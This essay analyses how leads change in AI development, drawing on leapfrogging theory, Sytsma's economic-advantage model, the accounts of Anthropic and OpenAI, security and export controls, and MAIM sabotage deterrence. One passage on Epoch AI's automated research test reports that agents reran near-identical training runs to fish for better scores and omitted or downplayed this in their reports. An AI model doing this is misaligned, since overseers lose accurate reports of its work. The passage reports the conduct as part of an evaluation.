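In 1700 income per person was about 50% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain, but by 1820 Britain was 14% ahead. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers an explanation for reversals like this. In its model, countries usually get better at an established technology by using it, and the leader's lead grows because it uses the technology most. Occasionally a new technology appears that is better given equal experience with both, but it is at first worse than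 what the leader already does, so the leader's firms have no reason to switch. The follower country has lower wages and less experience with the old technology, so its firms can profit from the new one. They gain experience with it and may eventually overtake the leader. The Dutch, for example, were ahead in shipping, banking and trade, and left cotton spinning to the English.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this to happen:

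- Wages are much higher in the leading country.
- The new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one (a low κ).
- The new technology eventually becomes much more productive than the old one.

The model also assumes that firms learn from everyone else in their country. A firm that switches early has to use a worse technology while its neighbours also benefit from what it learns, so it is better off waiting. This assumption fits AI companies badly because they keep much of what they learn to themselves. It can therefore be worthwhile for a leading company to work on a method that is worse today if it expects the method to overtake current ones later.

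Wages matter less in AI than they did in cotton spinning, but China's shortage of chips could have a similar effect. A developer with few chips has more reason to try a method that needs less computing power, even one that a rival with plenty of chips would find disappointing. If such a method later scaled better, Chinese developers could have more experience with it. American companies would still have more chips to use on it once they noticed its advantage.

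### Three changes of method in AI

The first change is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which makes much better use of large numbers of chips. The second change is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek followed with R1 about four months later. The third is the use of AI agents to do AI research, which became widespread in 2026 and affects how companies develop models more than the models themselves.

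| | Transformer | Reasoning models | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader before | Google | OpenAI, with Anthropic close | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, very close together |
| Leader after | OpenAI, until Google caught up in 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google close |
| Chips | Carried over and became more useful | Carried over | Carried over |
| Data | Text from the web carried over | Carried over, but developers also needed problems with checkable answers | Carried over |
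| Staff | General skills carried over, expertise in older designs did not | Mostly carried over | Judgement carries over, skill in writing code counts for less |
| Customers | Google kept its search users, but chatbots threatened its search business | Carried over | Carried over |

The transformer comes closest to a reset. Google had published the design, so the company had almost no head start, and OpenAI got further by training larger and larger versions. Google earned most of its money from advertising, much of it in search, so the replacement effect could explain why it was slower to offer a chatbot. But Google also had a reputation to lose if a chatbot gave its users false answers, and we can't separate the two motives from this one case. Henderson and Clark's explanation fits less well, since Google was using transformers in its search engine by 2019.

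Google's chips, data and staff also helped it to come back. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Google had not been so close to the top since February. A reset in research therefore made Google lose the lead for several years, but Google was still able to compete.

Reasoning models did little to change which developers led. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a base model it already had. A developer without a strong base model could not have followed so quickly. DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's outputs, if the distillation accusations are right. The four months between o1-preview and R1 understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. A year after that announcement,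 no Chinese model had passed o3 on Epoch AI's index.

Research agents have so far favoured the companies that were already ahead. Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score in October. These companies build the best agents and can use them before anyone else, so the change is competence-enhancing for them, meaning that it builds on skills they already have. In principle, agents should also help small companies with few engineers, but no such company has joined the leading group yet. People still often intervene in the agents' work, and the effect could be different once agents can do research without them.

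### If AI does the searching

Anthropic says that Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. In Brezis and colleagues' model, incremental progress strengthens the leader, and only breakthroughs threaten its lead. If AI speeds up incremental work but leaves breakthroughs to people, leaders should pull further ahead between breakthroughs. It therefore matters to followers whether AI can make breakthroughs too.

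*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a technique for improving a model after pretraining. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

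GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing baseline, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. Most of the technique seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Sol did not mention its own reruns in its report.

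Newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO, without citing a source for the idea. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. None of the models matched the original result, even when Epoch AI supplied the paper.

This suggests that publishing a method doesn't immediately remove its inventor's advantage, because a follower's AI may fail to make a known idea work. But the test covers only one method, and the agents had far less computing power than a frontier company could give them. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

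AI does better when it can improve a known method incrementally. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open AI systems, had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the record. Opus 5 closed 54% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 52%, so a Chinese open-weight model did almost as well as one of Anthropic's best. But none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and all the techniques that worked resembled published ones. On *InnoGym*, a set of 18 engineering and science tasks, some agents came up with new approaches but were too unreliable to gain much from them.

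AI can find new ideas in mathematics, as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP show. A computer can check a proof, but testing a new training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results. Larger budgets and better judgement about those results might therefore be enough for AI to find new training methods too.

If it does, a discovery may depend partly on luck and partly on how much each developer searches, as in Reinganum's model. Suppose the leader searches twice as fast as a single follower. It has a two-thirds chance of finding the next method first, but only a 30% chance of finding all of the next three first. If better AI lets it search 20 times as fast as the follower, those chances rise to 95% and 86%. In this illustration, a follower would still have a good chance of starting a shift if the leader had a modest advantage in chips, but might not if the leader had a large advantage in AI.

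Automated search could also make paradigm shifts more frequent. Suppose that half of all research carries over at each shift, that the leader gains two months a year on its rival between shifts, and that both start on each new method at the same time. The lead just after each shift then settles at six months if shifts come every three years, and at one month if they come every six months. If the leader instead starts on each new method three months early, these figures rise to nine months and four months. As shifts become more frequent, the old lead matters less and starting early on each new method matters more.

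## How deployment and reinvestment can make an economic lead widen

Chips and customers mostly keep their value when AI research changes direction, so a leader might build a lasting advantage on them even if rivals keep matching its methods. More customers bring in more money to buy chips, and they also give the leader more experience of how the technology performs, which helps to improve it. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) works out when these loops would make a lead widen by itself. The title is Sytsma's term for this situation. It concerns income and leaves open whether a much richer country could also dominate others by force, as in Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

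### Three gaps that feed each other

The model compares two blocs, each a country or a group of countries. It assumes that AI can do any work people can do, so a bloc can add workers by running more AI. There are three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- The technology gap, X, is the difference in how productive each worker is, human or AI.
- The deployment gap, Z, is the difference in how much work AI does in the economy.
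- The hardware gap, H, is the difference in how much AI each bloc has the chips, data centres and power to run.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the blocs are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. With time in years, the gaps change at these rates:

change in X = −δ_X × X + b × (the smaller of Z and H)

change in Z = −δ_Z × Z + u × X − k × (Z − H), where the last term applies only if Z is larger than H

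change in H = −δ_H × H + w × Y

The three δ terms are the rates at which the gaps erode. Technology gaps shrink as the follower copies the leader, deployment gaps shrink as the leader's market becomes saturated and the follower adopts AI too, and hardware gaps shrink as the follower builds its own data centres. Closing a fixed share of the gap each year on this logarithmic scale is the Gompertz form of diffusion. If δ_X is negative, the technology gap reinforces itself, because better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower.

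The other terms connect the gaps. Learning, b, is how much the leader's technology gains from using more AI. It depends on the smaller of Z and H because a bloc can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run. Uptake, u, is how much deployment increases as technology improves, and k is how much a hardware shortage limits deployment. Reinvestment, w, is how much a higher income speeds up hardware growth.

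Y is the income gap, also expressed as a logarithm. If investment responds quickly to productivity, Y equals X + Z when hardware is plentiful and X + H when it is scarce. If investment responds slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at once, and the rest follows as the leader builds up other capital.

### When the loops outrun erosion

Suppose that hardware is plentiful. A deployment gap of 1 adds b to the technology gap each year, while copying removes a share δ_X of it, so the technology gap settles at b/δ_X. In the same way, a technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of u/δ_Z. One trip round the loop therefore turns a deployment gap of 1 into a gap of bu/(δ_X × δ_Z). The lead widens if this is above 1, which means that

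b × u > δ_X × δ_Z

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It widens the lead when learning and uptake together are stronger than diffusion and saturation. The ratio of the first pair to the second works like Burtsev's reproduction number, except that the gain passes through customers instead of AI researchers.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can only use as much AI as it can run, so a hardware gap of 1 supports a technology gap of b/δ_X. The income gap is now X + H, so the hardware gap grows by w × X and shrinks by (δ_H − w) × H. A technology gap of 1 then supports a hardware gap of w/(δ_H − w). Provided that w is smaller than δ_H, the lead widens if

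b × w > δ_X × (δ_H − w)

In this loop, the leader spends its income on hardware, uses the hardware to run more AI, and learns from running it. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the leader if a poorer rival can't afford to build as fast.

Sytsma gives several illustrative scenarios. The table applies the two conditions to three of them. In each scenario, all three gaps erode at the same rate.

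| Scenario | Erosion per year | b, u and w | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.25 | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.01 | Lead shrinks (0.005 against 0.063) | Lead shrinks (0.0005 against 0.06) |
| Stable gap | 0.15 | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05 | Lead widens (0.08 against 0.023) | Lead shrinks (0.01 against 0.015) |
| Development flywheel | 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | Lead widens (0.81 against 0.04) | Lead widens (0.09 against 0.02) |

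In the stable-gap scenario, the same lead would widen if chips were plentiful and slowly fade if they were scarce. In the flywheel scenario, the lead widens either way. The logarithmic gaps eventually double about once a year with plentiful chips and about every four and a half years with scarce ones. Each doubling squares the ratio, so a threefold advantage becomes ninefold and then 81-fold.

### What the simulations found

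Nobody has measured most of these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covers 20 years and begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader gets a boost in technology, deployment and hardware. These months measure how long the boost lasts, not how far ahead the leader is in time. The largest boost, kept up for 24 months, would by itself put the leader about seven times ahead in all three.

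| Length of head start | Lead shrinks (fast investment / slow investment) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (fast / slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

The lead shrinks in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start. This is because, in the equations, the strength of the loops determines whether a lead widens or fades, regardless of its size. With a longer head start, a widening gap starts out larger, so more runs reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years. Slow investment mainly delays this.

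A 100-fold gap is extreme. If the blocs started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. In the other runs in which the lead widens, the leader's income by year 20 is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, which few people would call decisive.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. The reinvestment loop produced 80 of the rest, and the flywheel produced two. The flywheel rarely produces a gap that large by itself because deployment soon outgrows the hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main loop. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. A shorter essay by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 14.5 years for runs without it. Both figures exclude runs that would have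 needed more than 20 years, so the typical time could be longer, especially for the slower loops.

Sytsma also tested responses the follower could make once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20, counting only runs in which the gap would otherwise have reached 100-fold.

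| Response | Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The low success rate against self-reinforcing technology depends heavily on how Sytsma defines strong denial. Strong denial cuts learning and reinvestment by 30%, but it lowers the technology feedback by only 0.06 a year. Since that feedback can be as high as 0.50, 88% of self-reinforcing draws would still be self-reinforcing. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would succeed more often. But it's unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose either policy. It would need to control something the leader can't replace, such as a vital part of the chip supply chain.

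Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In runs with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it begins early, and half as often if it begins at a fivefold gap. But in the other runs, strong denial succeeds about equally often across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. For a follower facing the slower loops, the strength of the response may matter as much as its timing.

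### How far the assumptions decide the results

In the simulations, the technology feedback, −δ_X, is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of draws are therefore above zero, and all of these make the lead widen, because the right-hand side of each condition is then zero or negative. About 80% of simulated leads widen, but most of this divergence comes from the choice of range, so the figure is weak evidence of how likely a lead is to widen in reality.

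Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have self-reinforcing technology, and 78% of those reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. If only one run in ten had self-reinforcing technology, about 13% of all runs would reach a 100-fold gap, instead of half, and the slower loops would account for about two fifths of those, instead of 4%. Self-reinforcing technology is still much more likely to lead to dominance, but the 96% figure depends on how many runs include it.

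The upper limit of 0.50 also has a problem. Sytsma takes Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress, then assumes that half of the gain matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of it stays with the leader. This gives the leader an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year, which would widen the logarithmic gap by a constant 0.5 each year. In Sytsma's model, however, the number is used as a feedback rate, so the gap widens in proportion to its size. The two methods widen the gap equally only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

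Over time, a gap that grows in proportion to its size becomes far larger than one that widens by a fixed amount each year. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 1.65 times as good as its rival's, a logarithmic gap of 0.5. If the gap widens by 0.5 a year, the ratio reaches about 245 after ten years. If the gap instead grows in proportion to its size at a rate of 0.5 a year, the ratio reaches about 10³². Sytsma's model doesn't limit how good software can get, but real software would reach its limits long before that.

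A linear model can also misrepresent copying when the follower is far behind. Sytsma notes that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. It might not even become very large. Suppose, for example, that the technology gap reinforces itself at a rate of 0.3 a year, while copying follows the Nelson-Phelps equation with a diffusion rate of 0.1 a year. A small gap then widens by about 20% a year. In a linear model with the same early growth, a leader that is 1.5 times ahead would be 100 times ahead after about 12 years. With Nelson-Phelps copying, the lead stops growing once the leader is 6.7 times ahead.

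But catch-up could also weaken as the follower falls further behind, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic equation. Some leads that fade in Sytsma's model would then widen if they were large enough, so the size of the initial lead would matter.

Sytsma's range for diffusion may be too slow for AI. Sytsma bases it mainly on how quickly companies' research loses its value, and the fastest rate is 0.30 a year. Gan's diffusion rate for the United States and China is equivalent to nearly 1.3 a year, but it describes AI developers and may not apply to whole economies. If it did, the flywheel would need more than four times as much learning as it does at Sytsma's fastest rate.

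The range for reinvestment, by contrast, could be too low. Sytsma sets w between 0.003 and 0.1, representing AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. But the growth rate of hardware depends on this spending relative to the value of the hardware a bloc already has, which is far less than its GDP. Suppose that two blocs have the same amount of hardware, and the follower adds 50% each year. A leader with 10% more income, spending the same share of it, would add 55%, so its hardware would grow 5 percentage points a year faster. This implies a w of about 0.5, five times the highest value in the simulations. The hardware gap would also erode faster, because the leader's spending would be smaller relative to its larger stock, but the reinvestment loop would still be much stronger than Sytsma assumes.

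The model is also hard to apply to particular countries because it leaves out alliances and trade in AI services, and assumes that people can keep AI systems under control. Sytsma does relax the assumption that AI can fully replace human labour. If human labour remains important, extra AI raises output by less until AI does most of the work. This would change when a decisive economic advantage emerged, but would not necessarily prevent one.

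### What company accounts show so far

We can look for these loops in the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI. These are two American companies rather than two economies, and their combined annualized revenue is only about 0.1% of world GDP. But the loops should work similarly between companies if the one with more customers learns more and can buy more chips. The figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

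| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI had about two and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had 1.7 times OpenAI's. If the leader learned enough from deployment to stay ahead, OpenAI's lead should have grown. Anthropic's lead didn't grow in the next quarter either, when the ratio was still 1.7. The companies count sales through partners differently, so the ratios are imprecise, but this difference probably can't explain such a large reversal.

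Customers seem to switch quickly. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the tokens its customers use, so its income rises and falls with use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, lower prices and a greater focus on agents. In the model's terms, uptake is strong, but the deployment gap also erodes quickly.

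It is harder to tell from the accounts how much the companies learn from their customers. Anthropic has had more revenue than OpenAI since the second quarter of 2026, but the two companies still shared the top score on Epoch AI's index in October. Two quarters may be too short for extra customers to make a visible difference to the models. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company learns from its customers, because a company that charges less may serve more people and learn more from them.

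Reinvestment is easier to check, and so far it has not given the company with more revenue a clear advantage. If the two companies' adjusted figures are comparable, OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic about $14 billion. OpenAI could spend more than twice its revenue because investors covered the difference. The Straits Times reported that it was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. A follower's spending does not depend on its current income as long as investors expect it to catch up.

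Competition also limits how much money the leader can reinvest. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Much of the money that AI companies spend goes to suppliers that may also serve their rivals. In 2025, for instance, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of the two companies' accounts.

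Anthropic's accounts also suggest that hardware is scarce, a condition the reinvestment loop requires. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, estimates that this short-term computing power cost $5 billion.

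To replace this expensive capacity, Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments. The commitments alone are about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. They could create the kind of hardware advantage that Sytsma describes if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing quickly and rivals can't secure as much capacity. If its growth slows, the commitments would become a burden that a more cautious follower would not have.

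Profits have not yet funded this expansion. Anthropic's combined operating profit for the second and third quarters was only about $400 million. But it has raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of that when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The loops could be stronger between countries than between American companies. When customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, most of their money still pays for American technology, and American investors fund both companies. While export controls apply, a Chinese company can't legally use extra money to buy the best American chips. But the country with the best models might not gain the most from deployment. Sytsma argues in an essay that China could gain an economic advantage without the best models because it can use technology on a large scale and build infrastructure quickly.

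Anthropic seems to expect self-improving technology to matter more than its customers or chips. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

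## How a leader can protect and extend its lead

A developer whose AI improves AI could also use it to keep rivals behind. The AI could strengthen the developer's security or help its government disrupt rival projects. The developer could use its money and influence to secure scarce resources, such as chips and skilled staff, and to obtain favourable regulation.

These methods change different parts of the earlier equation for a follower that both copies and does its own research, dF/dt = a + δΔ, where Δ is the capability gap. Better security lowers δ, the diffusion rate, and interference lowers a, the speed of the follower's own research. Capturing resources lowers both δ and a, because a follower needs chips and engineers to use what it copies and to do its own research.

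The table uses the earlier example of a follower that is six months behind and makes 10 points of progress a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. It shows what happens if the leader keeps its pace and halves one or both parameters. The figures are illustrative, not estimates. The catch-up time assumes that the leader stops once the time lead stops changing.

| What the leader achieves | Time lead settles at | Catch-up time |
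|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 12 months |
| Security halves δ | 12 months | 24 months |
| Interference halves a | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| Capture halves both | 13.5 months | 35 months |

Interference hardly changes the time lead here because a copier that falls further behind has more to copy. It matters more once the leader stops, because the follower then runs out of things to copy and must rely on its own research. It would also matter more against a follower that copied less. If the follower got 8 of its 10 points from its own research, halving that research would eventually triple the time lead to 18 months. These changes are gradual. For example, after security halves δ, the time lead takes about ten months to grow from six months to nine.

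### A tipping point

In the table, δ stays the same however far ahead the leader is. But δ falls as the gap grows if Kokotajlo is right that a leader with much better AI is harder to hack and that a follower with much weaker AI copies too slowly.

Let G be the logarithm of the capability ratio, so that G is 0 when the two developers are level. In this illustration, the leader's faster research adds 0.02 to G each month. The diffusion rate is 0.1 a month when the developers are level and falls in proportion to e^(−G), so it halves whenever the capability ratio doubles. The gap then changes each month by

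0.02 − 0.1 × G × e^(−G)

| Capability ratio | G | Closed by copying each month | Net change in G each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | +0.011 |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 2.7 | 1 | 0.037 | −0.017 |
| 7.4 | 2 | 0.027 | −0.007 |
| 12.7 | 2.54 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.015 | +0.005 |

Copying does little to narrow a small gap, because there is little to copy, or a large one, because the follower can no longer access or use the leader's work. It narrows the gap most when the leader is 2.7 times as capable as the follower. A gap that starts below about 2.5 settles near 0.26, where the leader is 1.3 times as capable. If the gap starts above about 2.5, the leader's faster research outpaces copying, and the gap widens without limit. Two races with the same growth rates can therefore end very differently because one leader was briefly further ahead.

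The leader can also remove the resting point altogether. If security cuts the initial diffusion rate from 0.1 to below 0.054, or interference raises the leader's monthly advantage from 0.02 to above 0.037, copying always closes the gap more slowly than research widens it, so a lead of any size grows.

A burst of progress could also push the gap past the tipping point. If the leader's monthly advantage rises to 0.2 for a year, G peaks at about 2.3 and then shrinks, very slowly at first. If the burst lasts 15 months, G passes 2.54 and keeps growing after the burst ends. This assumes that the follower has no burst of its own, which would narrow the gap again.

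Nobody has measured how δ changes with the size of the gap between AI developers, so the tipping point could be much higher or might not exist. A lead past that point could also grow slowly. With an advantage of 0.02 a month, the ratio would take at least 35 months to double, and software might reach its limits first.

### Does AI that finds flaws favour the defender?

The tipping point depends on better AI making it harder to steal from a leader. Some evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given selected partners access to its Mythos models since April 2026 to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic says this access helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

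Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public list of flaws in open-source software, which had 37,966 entries in early November, only 217 of them marked "fixed". Since September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 flaws but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells security services, and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. But experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repair the bottleneck.

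An AI company can probably fix its own code faster than volunteers can fix an open-source project, because it has more staff and better AI, but it still depends on software that other people maintain. Its security depends on whether each flaw is repaired before an attacker can find it. If the follower's AI is six months behind at finding flaws, the leader has about six months to fix those that only its own AI can find. Faster AI progress helps the leader defend itself only if repairs speed up too. If progress cut the time lead to two months while repairs still took three, the follower would have a month to exploit each flaw.

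The leader can also use this head start to attack a rival, because its AI can find flaws in the rival's systems before the rival's AI does. The same ability could lower both δ and a.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

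Until everyone has switched, whoever knows about the weaknesses has the advantage. The companies have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. But rivals now know from the public alarm that there are weaknesses to find. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third might too.

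In the longer run the discovery should help defenders, but it will help the follower as much as the leader, since anyone can adopt the new standards. The leader's advantage is therefore likely to be temporary. Similarly, the evidence from software flaws shows that the leader can find weaknesses first, but not that its own security improves faster than its rivals' ability to break in.

### Export controls and other scarce resources

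Export controls are the clearest example of denying a follower a resource it needs. The United States restricts China's access to the best AI chips and to the machines that make them. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, argues that China can't easily replace these imports because its chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips use.

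A shortage of chips slows both research and copying, but it also gives the follower more reason to copy, since distillation reduces the computing power it needs. Chip controls could therefore shift a follower from research to copying, which would make the controls much less effective at extending the time lead unless security also improved.

Critics worry that export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, so the controls did not start China's effort, but they may have strengthened it. If so, they would lengthen the United States' lead now but leave China less dependent on foreign chips later. That trade-off might suit a leader who expects the next few years to be decisive, but it would look worse if AI progress turned out to be slow.

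A private company has weaker tools. It can outbid rivals for researchers, which slows the rivals' own research and leaves them with fewer people who can understand what they copy. It can sign long contracts for chips, but a supplier with few competitors, such as ASML, has bargaining power and could wait a few months to deal with the follower instead.

Regulation can help a leader if complying costs every developer the same amount, because that burdens the smallest developers most. But a rule that applies only to the most capable models slows the leader first.

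### Sabotage and the threat of sabotage

Direct interference could matter most during a burst of progress. In the earlier example, a leader three months ahead in time built a gap of 27 months of ordinary progress, but the gap stayed that wide for only one month before the follower's own burst began to narrow it. If sabotage stopped the follower for six months just before its burst, the gap would reach 36 months of ordinary progress and stay at least that wide for about five months. But the follower could also sabotage the leader. A six-month delay would turn a three-month lead into a three-month deficit, so the shorter the time lead, the more either side could gain from interfering first.

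In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this danger could restrain both sides. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, which would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default, and that the threat alone might make countries limit their own AI development. If MAIM worked, it would limit how large a lead could grow, because a leader that got too far ahead would provoke attacks that slowed it down.

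The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to show one difference. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and K the cost of striking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(K + (1 − π)D) / π

The worse the retaliation would be, the larger the prize must be to justify risking it. In the paper's model of an AI race, the cost of a disaster, D, drops out of the corresponding formula. A country that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway, so fear of disaster doesn't discourage either country from racing. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to add a penalty for racing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that it relies on disrupting a project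 before it succeeds and doesn't need retaliation afterwards.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

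These probabilities multiply to about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plausible argument can have an unlikely conclusion when every step has to hold.

A rival's progress is hard to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that visible chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for this reason. Progress may also come in bursts and at many sites, and the spying needed to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets. A state that misjudges its rival's progress could start a conflict over a false alarm or miss a breakthrough that leaves the rival dominant.

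Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise red line. They note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Ambiguity may make a cautious rival slow down, but it doesn't help a government decide when to attack. Even with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, METR could only place the company's speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so a foreign intelligence service would probably struggle to tell whether a rival had crossed a line.

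In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr warns of escalation. He argues that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, and that either might start a war over ambiguous evidence. In his view, nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and they propose agreed steps of escalation, inspections and regular talks to make them more manageable. Their reply is reasonable if states would threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends. It is weaker if, as Mazarr believes, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden defeat, because an official doctrine of sabotage could then create the fear it was meant to manage.

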